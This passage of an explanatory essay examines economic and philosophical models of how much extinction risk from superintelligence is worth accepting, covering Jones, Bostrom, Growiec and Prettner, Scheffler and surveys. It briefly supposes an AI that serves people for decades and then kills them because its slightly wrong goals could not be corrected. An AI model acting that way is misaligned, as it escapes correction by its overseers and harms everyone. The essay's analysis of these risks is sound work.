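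Now suppose medicine fails. Squaring the probability makes a 15% chance of 1,400 years worth only 31.5 years, which is less than the 40 they already have, so they should refuse. Yet they knew they would face this choice only if medicine failed, and they have learned nothing new about AI from its failure. This breaks the sure-thing principle, which requires a choice between two options to depend only on the circumstances in which their results differ. Briggs's review, *Risk and Rationality*, connects almost all the objections Buchak discusses to the charge that this kind of caution is incoherent.

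Her defence is that a cautious person cares about a gamble as a whole, including how bad its worst case is and how likely it is to end well. As long as medicine might still succeed, a launch is part of a plan that will probably end well, but once medicine has failed, the launch will probably kill them. Feeling differently about these two situations isn't silly, but someone who does must either bind themselves to their plan in advance or accept that they won't follow it.

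In *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), Richard Pettigrew proposes a way to keep expected utility theory by describing the outcomes in more detail. Dying in a gamble one chose may be worse than dying in some other way, because it includes having thrown away a safe alternative. But for this to lower the breakeven risk of the AI gamble from 97% to 83% when years count equally, a person would have to consider such a death about 237 good years worse than simply ceasing to exist. A penalty that large is hard to believe when death is instant and leaves no time for regret. Someone who values all years equally but would refuse a 90% risk is more likely to be giving extra weight to the worst case, as Buchak describes.

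## What do economic valuations of longer life imply about AI risk?

Economists use what people give up for small improvements in safety to estimate how much they value their lives. A few have used these estimates to calculate how large a risk from AI would be worth taking. Their answers range from almost zero to more than 90%, mainly because they disagree about how much people gain from getting richer and whether AI would also help people live longer.

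### The price of a small risk

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average this would save one life. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. It is not what anyone would pay to escape certain death, or the price at which anyone would agree to die. US government agencies use values of about $10 million or more when they set safety policy, according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*

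Jones had earlier converted this figure into a value for one year of life in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). If a 40-year-old has 40 years left and that remaining life is worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000, or about six times the $40,000 that an average American consumes in a year.

In theory, a year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c) dollars. Here u(c) is the value of living for a year while consuming c, on a scale where being dead is zero, and u′(c) is the value one more dollar of consumption would add. If a year is worth 6 units and an extra dollar is worth 1/40,000 of a unit, a person should pay up to $240,000 for another year.

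Economists have used this approach to value longer lives for whole populations. Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel estimated in 2006 that the increase in life expectancy since 1900 was worth more than $1.2 million to a typical American in 2000. In 2021, Andrew Scott, Martin Ellison and David Sinclair estimated that slowing ageing enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and that adding ten years this way would be worth $367 trillion. Ten years are worth almost ten times as much as one, so the value of extra years hardly declines over a decade in their model.

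### Why richer people pay more for extra years

How the price of a year changes with income depends on θ, the curvature over consumption. A higher θ means that extra spending loses its value faster as people get richer. Jones uses the formula

u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ) / (1 − θ)

or ū + ln c when θ is exactly 1, which economists call logarithmic utility. Consumption is measured so that today's American average is 1, and Jones sets the constant ū so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption at that level.

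If θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of a year of life, without limit. If θ is above 1, that value cannot exceed ū. When θ is 2, the ceiling is 7 and the average American is already at 6, so even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better. When θ is 3, a year would be only a twelfth better.

This is why richer people give up more consumption to live longer. An American whose consumption doubled would value a year of life at about $535,000 if θ is 1, and at just over $1 million if θ is 2. The year would be only slightly better, but the person would miss each dollar much less. Robert Hall and Charles Jones used this mechanism in 2007 to explain why countries spend a growing share of their income on health as they get richer.

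Jones infers that poor people should be more willing than rich people to risk their lives for higher living standards. That is plausible, but his formula can't be used to estimate how much more willing they should be. With a θ of 2, it implies that living on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than being dead, and with a θ of 3, the threshold is about $11,000. Billions of people live on less than these amounts, and few of them would say they would be better off dead.

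### From small risks to large ones

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from how people trade money against tiny risks of death, and applying it proportionally to large risks soon gives absurd results. At $10 million per life, a person should pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death and $5 million to avoid a 50% risk, but hardly anyone could afford the $5 million.

It is equally unreliable for estimating how much people should receive for taking a risk. The table below shows how much a person's consumption would have to rise, for the rest of their life, to make up for a single risk of immediate death. The second column multiplies the risk by six years of consumption, and the others use Jones's formula.

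| Risk of death | Simple multiplication | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| 5% | 30% | 37% | 46% | 65% |
| 10% | 60% | 95% | 200% | No amount is enough |
| 33% | 200% | About 1,900% | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

The four methods give nearly the same result at a 1% risk. Data on what people pay for safer cars, or the extra wages they demand for dangerous jobs, therefore provide little evidence about which θ is right. Yet the choice of θ determines whether any amount of wealth could justify a 10% risk.

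A different problem is that the price of a year may not hold over centuries. Jones obtained $250,000 a year by dividing the value of an ordinary life equally among its next 40 years. At that price, another 1,360 years would be worth $340 million to each person, but there is no market evidence of what a person's nine-hundredth year is worth.

These prices also come from people who reduce their own risk of death while expecting their families and society to survive, so the prices leave out whatever else people would lose if everyone died together.

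### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the first model in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), a planner chooses how many years to run a powerful AI to maximise everyone's expected welfare. Each year raises consumption by 10%, compared with the 2% that Americans are used to, but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Both the growth and the danger stop once the planner switches the AI off. Jones admits that he made up the 1% figure.

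Another year of AI gives people 10% more consumption and a 1% chance of losing everything ahead of them. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The AI is worth running for another year as long as 10% is more than 1% of v, so the planner should stop when

v = g/δ

where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. In this case v has to reach 10. It starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

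If θ is 1, v rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, so the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a total risk of 33%. If θ is 2, v reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a total risk of 4%. If θ is 3, the planner stops the AI after 2.4 years, with a total risk of about 2%.

The one-in-three risk is therefore the total danger of a programme that the planner could stop at any time, not a breakeven risk. If the same planner had to choose between today's consumption and a single gamble on 55 times as much, the breakeven risk would be 40%.

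The result is also sensitive to its assumptions. If the danger were 2% a year instead of 1%, g/δ would be 5. The starting v of 6 would already be above that, so the planner would never switch the AI on, whether θ is 1, 2 or 3. But in the 2025 paper, Jones uses a newer figure of $56,000 for average consumption, which makes a year of life worth only about 4.5 years of consumption. With that value and a θ of 1, a planner facing a 2% yearly danger would run the AI for five years and accept a total risk of almost 10%.

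### A single gamble on wealth and longer life

Jones's second model is closer to Bostrom's. The planner either adopts AI, with a one-time risk that it kills everyone immediately, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people die at a constant rate of 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, which Jones calls a singularity. In some versions, AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

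The table shows the breakeven risks. Jones reports the results for θ values of 1.01, 2 and 3, and his formula gives the results for 1.5.

| θ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 34% | 17% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

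When AI only makes people richer, the breakeven risk is high if θ is close to 1 and falls steeply as θ rises. In slides from August 2025, Jones gives the limit for a θ of 2 or 3 as "2% or less", but in the working paper that is true only for 3. Even infinite consumption justifies little risk at these values, because the value of a year of life can't rise above the ceiling. Ordinary growth without AI would also provide about half of the possible gain when θ is 2, and two-thirds when it is 3.

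If θ is 3, halving the death rate raises the breakeven risk from 1.9% to 26.5%, almost entirely because people live longer. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, so with a 1% death rate the value of future years shrinks by 2% annually, and a life expectancy of 100 years counts as 50 years today. With a 0.5% death rate it shrinks by 1.5%, and a life expectancy of 200 years counts as about 67. The breakeven risk would therefore be 1 − 50/67, or 25%, even if incomes didn't rise.

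Longer life keeps its value because it adds new years instead of improving years that are already nearly as good as they can get. A fourth television adds little to a year, but another year of life adds everything a year contains. A summary of a talk by Jones at Markus' Academy, a Princeton lecture series, describes the resulting tradeoff as "lives vs lives" instead of lives against consumption. For a person who would otherwise die of cancer, a lower risk of cancer can directly offset a new risk from AI.

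But Jones assumes that years don't lose value as life gets longer, apart from the 1% discount, while the experiments on attitudes to lifespan suggest that they do. Applying the γ of 0.26 from Bostrom's main models to the discounted years would lower the breakeven risk from 25% to 19%. Caution about the length of life therefore reduces the risk worth taking to live longer, but much less than caution about consumption reduces the risk worth taking to get rich.

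### What happens without discounting

Jones's planner counts people born in the future as well as those now alive. But the birth rate and the discount rate enter his formulas only as a single number, the discount rate minus the birth rate, which he sets at 1%. So the table would be the same for a planner who counted only people alive today and discounted their future by 1% a year.

As the discount rate falls, the acceptable risk depends more on whether AI lengthens life or brings only wealth. If AI brings only wealth, a planner who gives full weight to the distant future should accept almost no risk, because extinction would destroy an endless future and wealth could improve that future only up to the ceiling. Jones finds that the planner should accept a high risk if AI also lengthens life. In a version with very little discounting, where AI makes consumption infinite and halves the death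 rate, the breakeven risk is above 90% even when θ is 3.

Part of the reason is that Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. He therefore gives another example without that effect, in which the same number of people are born every year and each lives for 100 years. If AI doubled the lifespans of people alive today and of every future generation, a planner who didn't discount the future at all would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction.

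This works only if we would otherwise never extend life. Suppose ordinary research would double lifespans a century from now. Launching AI today would help only the people who lived before that breakthrough, while a catastrophe would also prevent every later generation from existing. A planner who gave every generation full weight should accept almost no risk. But a breakthrough in a hundred years would come too late to change the calculation for people now alive.

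The result also depends on how the planner values a larger population. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) considers a case in which AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk was 52% when twice as many people counted as twice as good, 36% when the value of population grew logarithmically, and 8% with a more cautious formula.

### Growth without AI, and time to make it safer

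In Jones's first model, the economy stops growing when the planner switches the AI off. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds ordinary growth of 2% a year. With θ close to 1 and a 1% yearly risk, this shortens the optimal time to keep the AI running from 37 years to 15 and lowers the total risk from about 31% to 14%. The change was mostly modest where AI growth was faster or θ was higher.

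Houlden also asked whether a six-month pause would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. He assumed AI would raise growth to 30%. The pause helped only when θ was low and either people discounted the future slowly or the pause cut the yearly risk to 0.9%. At best, it raised the value of the future by about 3%. In the other cases it did harm because it delayed the benefits.

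More cautious planners had less use for a pause because the danger in this model grows with each year the AI is used. A planner with a θ of 3 would run the AI for only two or three years, which leaves little risk for safety work to remove, while one with a θ close to 1 would run it for decades. If the danger came all at once at launch, as in Bostrom's models, caution would not reduce the benefit of a pause in this way.

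Houlden then calculated the best length of a pause if each year of safety work cut the danger by 10% or 20%. In August 2025, he announced that his code had found local optima, which are better than similar choices but not necessarily the best overall. The pause lengths in his original table are therefore unreliable. He left the table in place and linked to corrected code, under which pausing is worthwhile in some cases.

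In Jones's model, halving the death rate justifies a 25% risk of catastrophe, but only when the choice is between AI now and no AI ever. If the same gamble is put into Bostrom's timing formula, which allows for waiting, and safety improves by 10% a year, the highest risk that justifies launching now is only about 4%. Someone who accepted all of Jones's assumptions about longer life should therefore still wait if the risk today were 10%.

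### A much stricter planner

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) conclude that society should tolerate far less risk. Their planner chooses between a world where consumption grows by 1.75% a year and one where AI takes over the most important decisions. If the AI shares human goals, growth could reach 30% a year. If it doesn't, everyone dies immediately. With a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45% if θ is 1, but only 0.28% if θ is 1.5, the value Growiec and Prettner consider realistic. If θ is 2, the limit is about 0.001%.

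These tiny figures come more from an assumption about life today than from caution. In their formula, life has no value when consumption is at the minimum needed to survive. Their published results fit a present consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum, as if people who spend $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar a year. People that far above the minimum are already close to the highest value the formula allows, so growth can hardly make them better off.

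This conflicts with what people pay for safety. With a θ of 1.5, it implies that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, instead of the six Jones uses, and that the value of a statistical life is roughly $700 million. In the next table, the growth and discount rates are still Growiec and Prettner's, but a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

| θ | Limit in Growiec and Prettner | Limit if a year is worth six years of consumption |
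|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

AI also doesn't extend their planner's life, though they acknowledge that lower mortality, as in Jones's paper, would favour the gamble. If 1 percentage point of their 3% discount rate represents ordinary deaths, and a successful AI halves the death rate, the limit for a θ of 1.5 would rise from 0.28% to about 17%, even with their assumption about life today.

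Growiec and Prettner consider a danger that Jones and Bostrom leave out, which is that an AI might serve people well for decades and then kill them, perhaps because its goals were slightly wrong from the start and nobody could correct them. With a θ of 1.5, their planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after AI took over.

For people now alive, a catastrophe that late matters only if AI has extended their lives. Suppose a successful launch gave everyone Bostrom's very low death rate, but AI was certain to kill the survivors after 196 years. People would live for about 183 years on average instead of 1,400, and the breakeven risk of dying at launch would fall from 97% to 78%. A delayed catastrophe is therefore a much weaker objection for people now alive than for a planner who cares about every later generation.

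### How much to spend on safety

In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it less dangerous. He compares the problem with Covid. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in economic activity when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending about 5% of GDP every year, if the spending eliminated the risk.

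The comparison shows that a rich country can bear a large cost to avoid deaths, but not that it chose the right amount. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that hardly anyone thinks 4% was optimal. He, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow had earlier estimated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid Covid altogether, assuming it would kill 0.44% of people.

His model then accounts for how effective the spending would be. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in about ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would lower it by 0.25 percentage points. Jones finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. In 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, though in a third of them it was zero.

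These figures appear too high for the risks he assumes. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. At $10 million per life, cutting the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000 per person. The model seems to compare the safety gained from ten years of spending with the cost of one year. If all ten years of costs are included, the best amount to spend in his main case is zero for a 1% risk, about 8% of GDP a year for a 5% risk, and about 16% for a 10% risk.

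The model can therefore still be used to defend enormous spending if the risk is put at 10%, but not if it is put at 1%. Even at 1%, much cheaper measures could be worthwhile. In the slides, Jones says that spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, is straightforward to justify. That is about $300 per American, and it would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by just 0.003 percentage points.

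Spending on safety can also reduce the risk. A person who would accept a 10% risk if nothing could be done about it should not accept the same risk if a modest payment would halve it, so a high breakeven risk is not an argument against safety work.

### Why Jones and Bostrom reach different figures

Jones's most cautious planner accepts a risk of about 2% for wealth and 25% for longer life, while a 97% risk is acceptable in Bostrom's simplest model. Both analyses compare launching now with never launching, but nearly all their other assumptions differ.

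| | Jones's second model | Bostrom's simplest model |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Present and future people | People now alive |
| Main benefit | Faster growth, sometimes longer life | Much longer life |
| Life expectancy without AI | 100 years | 40 years |
| Life expectancy after success | 100 or 200 years | 1,400 years |
| Discounting | 1% a year, after allowing for births | None |
| Breakeven risk | 2–5% for growth if θ is 2 or 3, 25–30% with half the death rate | 97% |

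The choice of whose welfare to count explains little of the gap between Jones's and Bostrom's figures, since Jones's formula gives the same results for people now alive. The length of life matters far more. Jones's planner would accept a 25% risk for a doubled lifespan alone. Without discounting, the breakeven risk becomes 50%. It rises to 93% if success gives 1,400 years of life instead of 200, and reaches Bostrom's 97% if people also have only 40 years left without AI instead of 100.

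The same steps work in reverse. If success only doubled the 40 years that Bostrom's average person has left, and that person discounted the future by 3% a year, the breakeven risk would be 23%. An economist who accepts a 25% risk and a philosopher who accepts 97% may therefore agree about how to value life and disagree only about how much AI would extend it and how heavily to discount future years.

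Bostrom and Jones differ over how much better life could become. Many of Bostrom's calculations assume that a year of life after a successful launch would be twice as good as a year now. In Jones's model, wealth alone could never make life twice as good for an average American if θ is 2 or 3, and would require a 400-fold rise in consumption to do so if θ is 1. A doubling would have to come from things that consumption doesn't measure well, such as better health, more free time or new kinds of experience.

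The ceiling in Jones's formula may also be too rigid. Houlden cites an argument by the economist Philip Trammell that new products can raise it. No amount of money could buy antibiotics a thousand years ago, so the best possible life then was worse than the best possible life today. If superintelligence invented products that don't exist today, people could gain more from it than their current spending suggests, and would have reason to accept a somewhat higher risk.

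## Do present people lose more than their own remaining years if everyone dies?

When Bostrom says that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence, he is comparing two very different futures. In one, the eight billion people now alive die over the next century while others are born and take their place, whereas in the other they all die together and nobody follows them. The calculations so far count only the years of life each person would lose, and leave out anything else that people now alive would lose if humanity ended, such as the future of their families and of what they have worked for.

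The philosopher Samuel Scheffler pointed out that most of us would think it a disaster if we learned that no more children would ever be born, even though nobody would die sooner. By contrast, everyone knows that all the people now alive will one day be dead, and no government treats this as an emergency.

### Scheffler's asteroid

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks us to imagine that we will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. By "afterlife" he means only that other people will go on living after us.

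He expects that few people would be indifferent to the asteroid just because they wouldn't live to see it hit. If he is right, people care about some things that they will never experience. He also doubts that many would weigh the end of joy and love against the end of torture and oppression to decide whether the asteroid was bad on balance. He thinks they would simply be dismayed, because valuing something partly means wanting it to last.

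Many activities would also seem less worthwhile. A cancer researcher might lose heart because a cure is probably a long way off, and even one found tomorrow would help people only briefly. Scheffler thinks the same is true of much political activism, construction and environmental work, but he is less sure about art and scholarship.

The asteroid would also kill any friends and relatives who outlived us, which could explain much of the dismay. Scheffler therefore adds an example from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has been able to have a child for 25 years but people still live out their lives. According to a review of *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he assumes that such a world would suffer widespread "apathy, anomie, and despair". Knowing that we will die doesn't have this effect on us, so he concludes that, in this one respect,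 the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

The argument only partly applies to an AI catastrophe, because if an AI killed everyone overnight, nobody would be left to despair. In their comments on the lectures, Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt say this despair gives each of us a self-interested reason to want humanity to continue. That reason counts mainly against living for years under a known, high risk. But Scheffler's other point, that people care about what happens after their deaths, also applies to a sudden catastrophe.

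People's projects can also be a reason to launch a superintelligence. If it succeeds, a scientist trying to cure cancer might see a cure in her lifetime. But even without superintelligence, she can hope that later generations will finish her work, and a catastrophe would prevent that.

### Future strangers or the people we love?

Mark Johnston, who reviewed the book for Boston Review, doubts that future strangers matter more to us than people we know. We couldn't value anything without oxygen or the Big Bang either, he says, but it would be absurd to conclude that they matter more to us than our families. He suggests another reason for our calm about ordinary death. We have always loved people as mortals, so we have partly come to terms with losing them, but we don't think of humanity as having a natural lifespan.

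Johnston then proposes a fairer test. Suppose everyone you care about is in a prison that will be bombed in an hour. If you save them, they will live normal lives, but a doomsday device will wipe out humanity after the last of them dies. Because future people would greatly outnumber the prisoners, even a weak concern for strangers might outweigh your concern for the people you love. Johnston therefore changes the example so that your own infertile tribe makes up half of humanity, and the other half would survive for only about seven more generations. He says he doesn't know what he would choose.

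This is close to the choice AI presents, because accepting a risk of extinction to live longer also puts people alive today ahead of those who would come later. Scheffler's examples don't include that conflict. In the infertility case, for example, nobody has to give up anything to keep humanity going.

Other philosophers doubt that the despair would be as deep as Scheffler predicts. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, argues that value and meaning might survive robustly in both of Scheffler's scenarios. The value of friendship, music and good food doesn't obviously depend on future generations. Another reply is that people might have enough worthwhile projects left to make up for the ones they lost, yet still be right to mourn the end of humanity. *Valuing the "afterlife"* (2023) notes that people's behaviour suggests they value future generations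 much less than present ones, and disputes Scheffler's argument that they secretly value them more.

Even if Scheffler is right, his argument may support concern for only a few generations. Johnston points out that it could be enough, to keep a person from despair, for humanity to last a while after their death. We know that the universe will eventually become uninhabitable, and hardly anyone stops working because of it.

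### The dispute over Bostrom's paper

Several critics objected that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* ignores such concerns. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, complained that it combines a focus on existing people with an "impoverished" account of what is good for them. He argued that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Haggstrom similarly objected that most of the paper considers people's well-being and leaves out their other preferences. He calls it paternalism to reply that people are confused about what they really want, and he rejects that reply when pursuing a longer life means accepting a 95% chance that everyone is killed.

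The objection is compatible with the person-affecting view. If someone alive today wants above all for humanity to survive, extinction would frustrate that wish. A version of the view that counts people's life goals, as well as the length and pleasantness of their lives, would therefore give humanity's survival some indirect weight. Such preferences could also count against a successful launch. One reader noted that many people, religious or not, distrust the pursuit of immortality and might find a world of 1,400-year lives repellent.

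Bostrom argues in his paper that concern for others roughly cancels out. Old people may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while young people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents. This argument works well for people who are already alive. With safety progress of 10% a year, an 80-year-old has a launch-now threshold of about 32% and a 20-year-old has one of 0.3%. If each cares as much about the other as about themselves, both should use the average of their death rates, which gives a threshold of 19%. Concern for living relatives hardly matters to the choice between launching now and never launching, because they would get the long lives too.

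This balancing argument doesn't work for grandchildren who haven't been born. A catastrophe would prevent them from existing, but a delay of a few years would do them little harm, so concern for them is almost entirely a reason for caution. There is no matching group of people closer to death than we are to offset that concern. In the forum discussion, Bostrom agreed that people also prefer the world not to end, but said this belonged in the separate analysis of existential risk that he had set aside.

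Critics asked why anyone would want an analysis without it. One compared the paper's stance to that of someone who doesn't mind killing others to avoid dying, and said that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. Under the simple model, people with 30 years left should have accepted a 97.9% risk of extinction for a chance at 1,400 years of life. We exist partly because nobody offered earlier generations this gamble, or because they would have refused it.

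The comparison is unfair to the view, which gives every living stranger full weight. But the example of earlier generations is a good one. Most people are glad that their ancestors didn't risk humanity's survival for the sake of their own, and would be glad even if the odds had favoured those ancestors.

Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct. He said it may be one part of a more complicated truth, or one faction in a "moral parliament", in which someone unsure about ethics gives rival theories seats according to how plausible they seem. He thinks it is useful to study one part at a time, as he did in his earlier papers on future generations.

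Haggstrom expected a defence like this, calling the paper's statement of its limits "a kind of deniability clause" and saying that Bostrom is responsible for choosing what to publish first and what to postpone. Philosophers normally study one moral theory at a time, and Bostrom's title and introduction state the restriction. But Bostrom also writes, without qualification, that surgery is "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence. A reader who cares about future generations has no reason to accept that, because human extinction would prevent those generations from existing and a failed operation would not.

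The two sides also disagreed about how much governments care about the future. One critic pointed out that climate policy looks decades ahead and that plans for nuclear waste cover hundreds of years. Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on such long-term projects than on their present citizens, and run up debts that later generations will have to pay. He thinks governments act more as if they serve existing citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. He is probably right, but this shows only that governments don't give future people equal weight. The critic made the weaker claim that governments would not be indifferent to extinction if everyone now alive could first live out a happy life.

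### How much would humanity's end have to matter?

We can add this concern to the simple model. Suppose that, apart from their own death, a person considers the end of humanity as bad as losing their own remaining life k times over. With 40 years left, that is a loss of 40k years. Launching now is then better than never launching if

(1 − x) · 1,400 − x · 40k > 40

which rearranges to

x < 34 / (35 + k)

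If k is zero, the breakeven risk is 97%, as before. It falls to 50% if k is 33 and to 10% if k is 305. The last column of the table below adds the same loss to the timing model, with safety progress of 10% a year. This calculation assumes that people mind the end of humanity equally whether it comes during their lifetimes or later.

| k | Equivalent loss in years | Breakeven risk | Launch-now threshold |
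|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 97% | 19% |
| 1 | 40 | 94% | 18% |
| 10 | 400 | 76% | 15% |
| 33 | 1,320 | 50% | 11% |
| 100 | 4,000 | 25% | 6% |
| 305 | 12,200 | 10% | 2% |

These values of k are very high. If someone cared only about their own life and humanity's survival, a k of 1 would mean being willing to die today to prevent certain extinction after their natural death, which many people might do. With a k of 33, they would die to lower the chance of extinction by 3 percentage points. With a k of 305, they would die to lower it by a third of a point, which few people would do.

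Such high values are necessary only because a successful launch is worth so much. It offers the equivalent of 35 ordinary remaining lives, so adding one more life to the loss makes little difference. The next table shows the results when success is worth less. In each row, k is measured relative to the value of the person's ordinary remaining life under the same assumptions.

| What success offers | Breakeven risk if k = 0 | If k = 1 | k needed for 50% | k needed for 10% |
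|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all equal | 97% | 94% | 33 | 305 |
| 1,400 years, γ = 0.26 | 93% | 87% | 12 | 115 |
| 1,400 years, 3% discount rate | 44% | 28% | Already below | 6 |
| 75 more years | 65% | 48% | 0.9 | 16 |
| 20 more years | 33% | 20% | Already below | 3.5 |

A person who expects AI to add 20 years to their life, and who minds the end of humanity as much as their own death, should accept a risk of at most 20%. Concern for humanity's future therefore most affects the risk acceptable to people who discount the future or expect only modest gains in lifespan. People who expect 1,400 years of life and value those years fully can care a great deal about humanity and still prefer a very risky launch to no launch.

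However, humanity might end even if AI is never launched. Suppose that without a launch, humanity has a 5% chance of ending after everyone now alive has died, and that a successful launch would remove that risk. The breakeven risk for someone with a k of 305 then rises from 10% to about 14%. As k grows without limit, the breakeven risk falls towards 5% rather than zero, because someone who cares only about humanity's survival would compare the two extinction risks directly.

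When people can wait, even a mild concern for the future can greatly reduce the risk they should accept. One reader of Bostrom's paper supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching after 9.4 years maximizes their own life expectancy at 910 years, with a 19% risk. Waiting about 19.6 years lowers the risk to 6% and still gives 819 expected years, because life expectancy changes slowly near the best date.

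### How much do people mind extinction?

Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills nearly everyone and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and humanity might last for a very long time. In a 2019 study, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested whether other people agree. They asked about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone.

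Nearly everyone ranked extinction as the worst outcome. But in the basic version of the question, only about a quarter agreed with Parfit that going from 80% of people dying to 100% was a greater loss than going from none to 80%. When the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, nearly half agreed. When the researchers added that humanity would otherwise have a long and wonderful future, about three-quarters agreed.

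Taken literally, the basic answers imply a low k. If every death is equally bad, the step from no deaths to 80% is a loss of 0.8 remaining lives per living person. The step from 80% to 100% is a loss of another 0.2, plus k for the end of humanity. Someone who thinks the first step is worse must therefore have a k below 0.6. In the simple model, a k of 0.6 would lower the breakeven risk only from 97% to 95.5%.

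This doesn't conflict with a willingness to die for humanity. A person who would do that would probably also die to save a billion living strangers. If so, the centuries of life those strangers might gain from AI count in favour of the launch. Concern for others therefore strengthens the case both for and against launching, and the choice depends on how bad extinction is compared with the deaths of everyone now alive.

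However, the answers about a wonderful future seem closer to the AI gamble. If superintelligence could make life as good as its supporters hope, a catastrophe would destroy the chance of that future for everyone who might have lived in it, while waiting would usually preserve that chance. In those answers, most people judge the loss of the future to be greater than 60% of the loss from everyone's deaths. The survey sets no upper limit for them, so we can't tell whether their k is 1 or 1,000.

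In later studies of about 2,100 people in the United States and China, Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people want society to do much more to prevent extinction. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to be around 30% before preventing it became the highest priority. These answers suggest that people care about humanity's future but don't think it outweighs everything else.

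A defender of Bostrom's paper used the 2019 study to argue that ordinary people are not longtermists, and also cited falling birth rates and weak action on climate change. These are poor measures of how much people mind extinction. A couple who choose not to have children may still want other people to have them.

### A 97% risk for everyone, or certain death for 97%

Under the simple model, a 97% risk of extinction is as bad as a lottery certain to kill 97% of people. The critic who compared the two wanted to show that accepting the extinction risk is horrible. He argued that the lottery is plainly horrible, and that the extinction risk is even worse for anyone who cares about future generations.

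He expected people to look for other differences and adjusted the lottery to remove them. If the lottery seems unfair, everyone can face the same odds. If survivors would be lonely, it can select whole groups of families and friends. If superintelligence would bring benefits besides long life, the survivors can have those too. He added that the problem doesn't depend on the 97% figure. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the optimal launch under Bostrom's timing model comes at a 32% risk. The corresponding lottery would kill 2.6 billion people.

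Even with these adjustments, somebody still carries out the lottery, and the survivors gain their long lives through the killing of others. In the shared gamble, nobody profits from anyone else's death. The gamble can therefore be worse than the lottery for future generations and still be less wrong overall. Bostrom similarly said that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance.

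To remove that difference too, suppose everyone could take a pill with a 97% chance of killing them and a 3% chance of giving them 1,400 years, with each person's result independent of the others'. Nobody selects the victims, and the individual odds are the same as before. Most people would still refuse, but probably because they think the odds are terrible for them rather than because taking the pill would wrong anyone. Their refusal reflects a caution about long-odds gambles that the simple model also leaves out.

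If everyone took the pill, about 250 million people would survive and humanity would continue. The loss of 40k years would therefore apply only to the shared gamble. A person with a k of 33 who counts all years equally should accept a risk of up to 97% from the pill but only 50% from a launch, although both put their own life at risk in the same way. The simple model treats these choices the same because it includes each person's chance of dying but not whether people die together.

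### Is it worse if people die together?

Decision theorists have studied this question for smaller disasters. In 1980, Ralph Keeney showed that two common ideas about public safety conflict: that risks should be shared equally, and that a small chance of many deaths is worse than a larger chance of few deaths, even if the average number of deaths is the same. The second idea is called catastrophe aversion.

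Suppose one of two people must face a 20% risk of death, or both can face an independent risk of 10%. The average number of deaths is 0.2 either way. Equal risks raise the chance that nobody dies from 80% to 81%, but they also raise the chance that both die from zero to 1%. If u₀, u₁ and u₂ are the values of no deaths, one death and two deaths, equal risks are better only if

u₀ + u₂ > 2u₁

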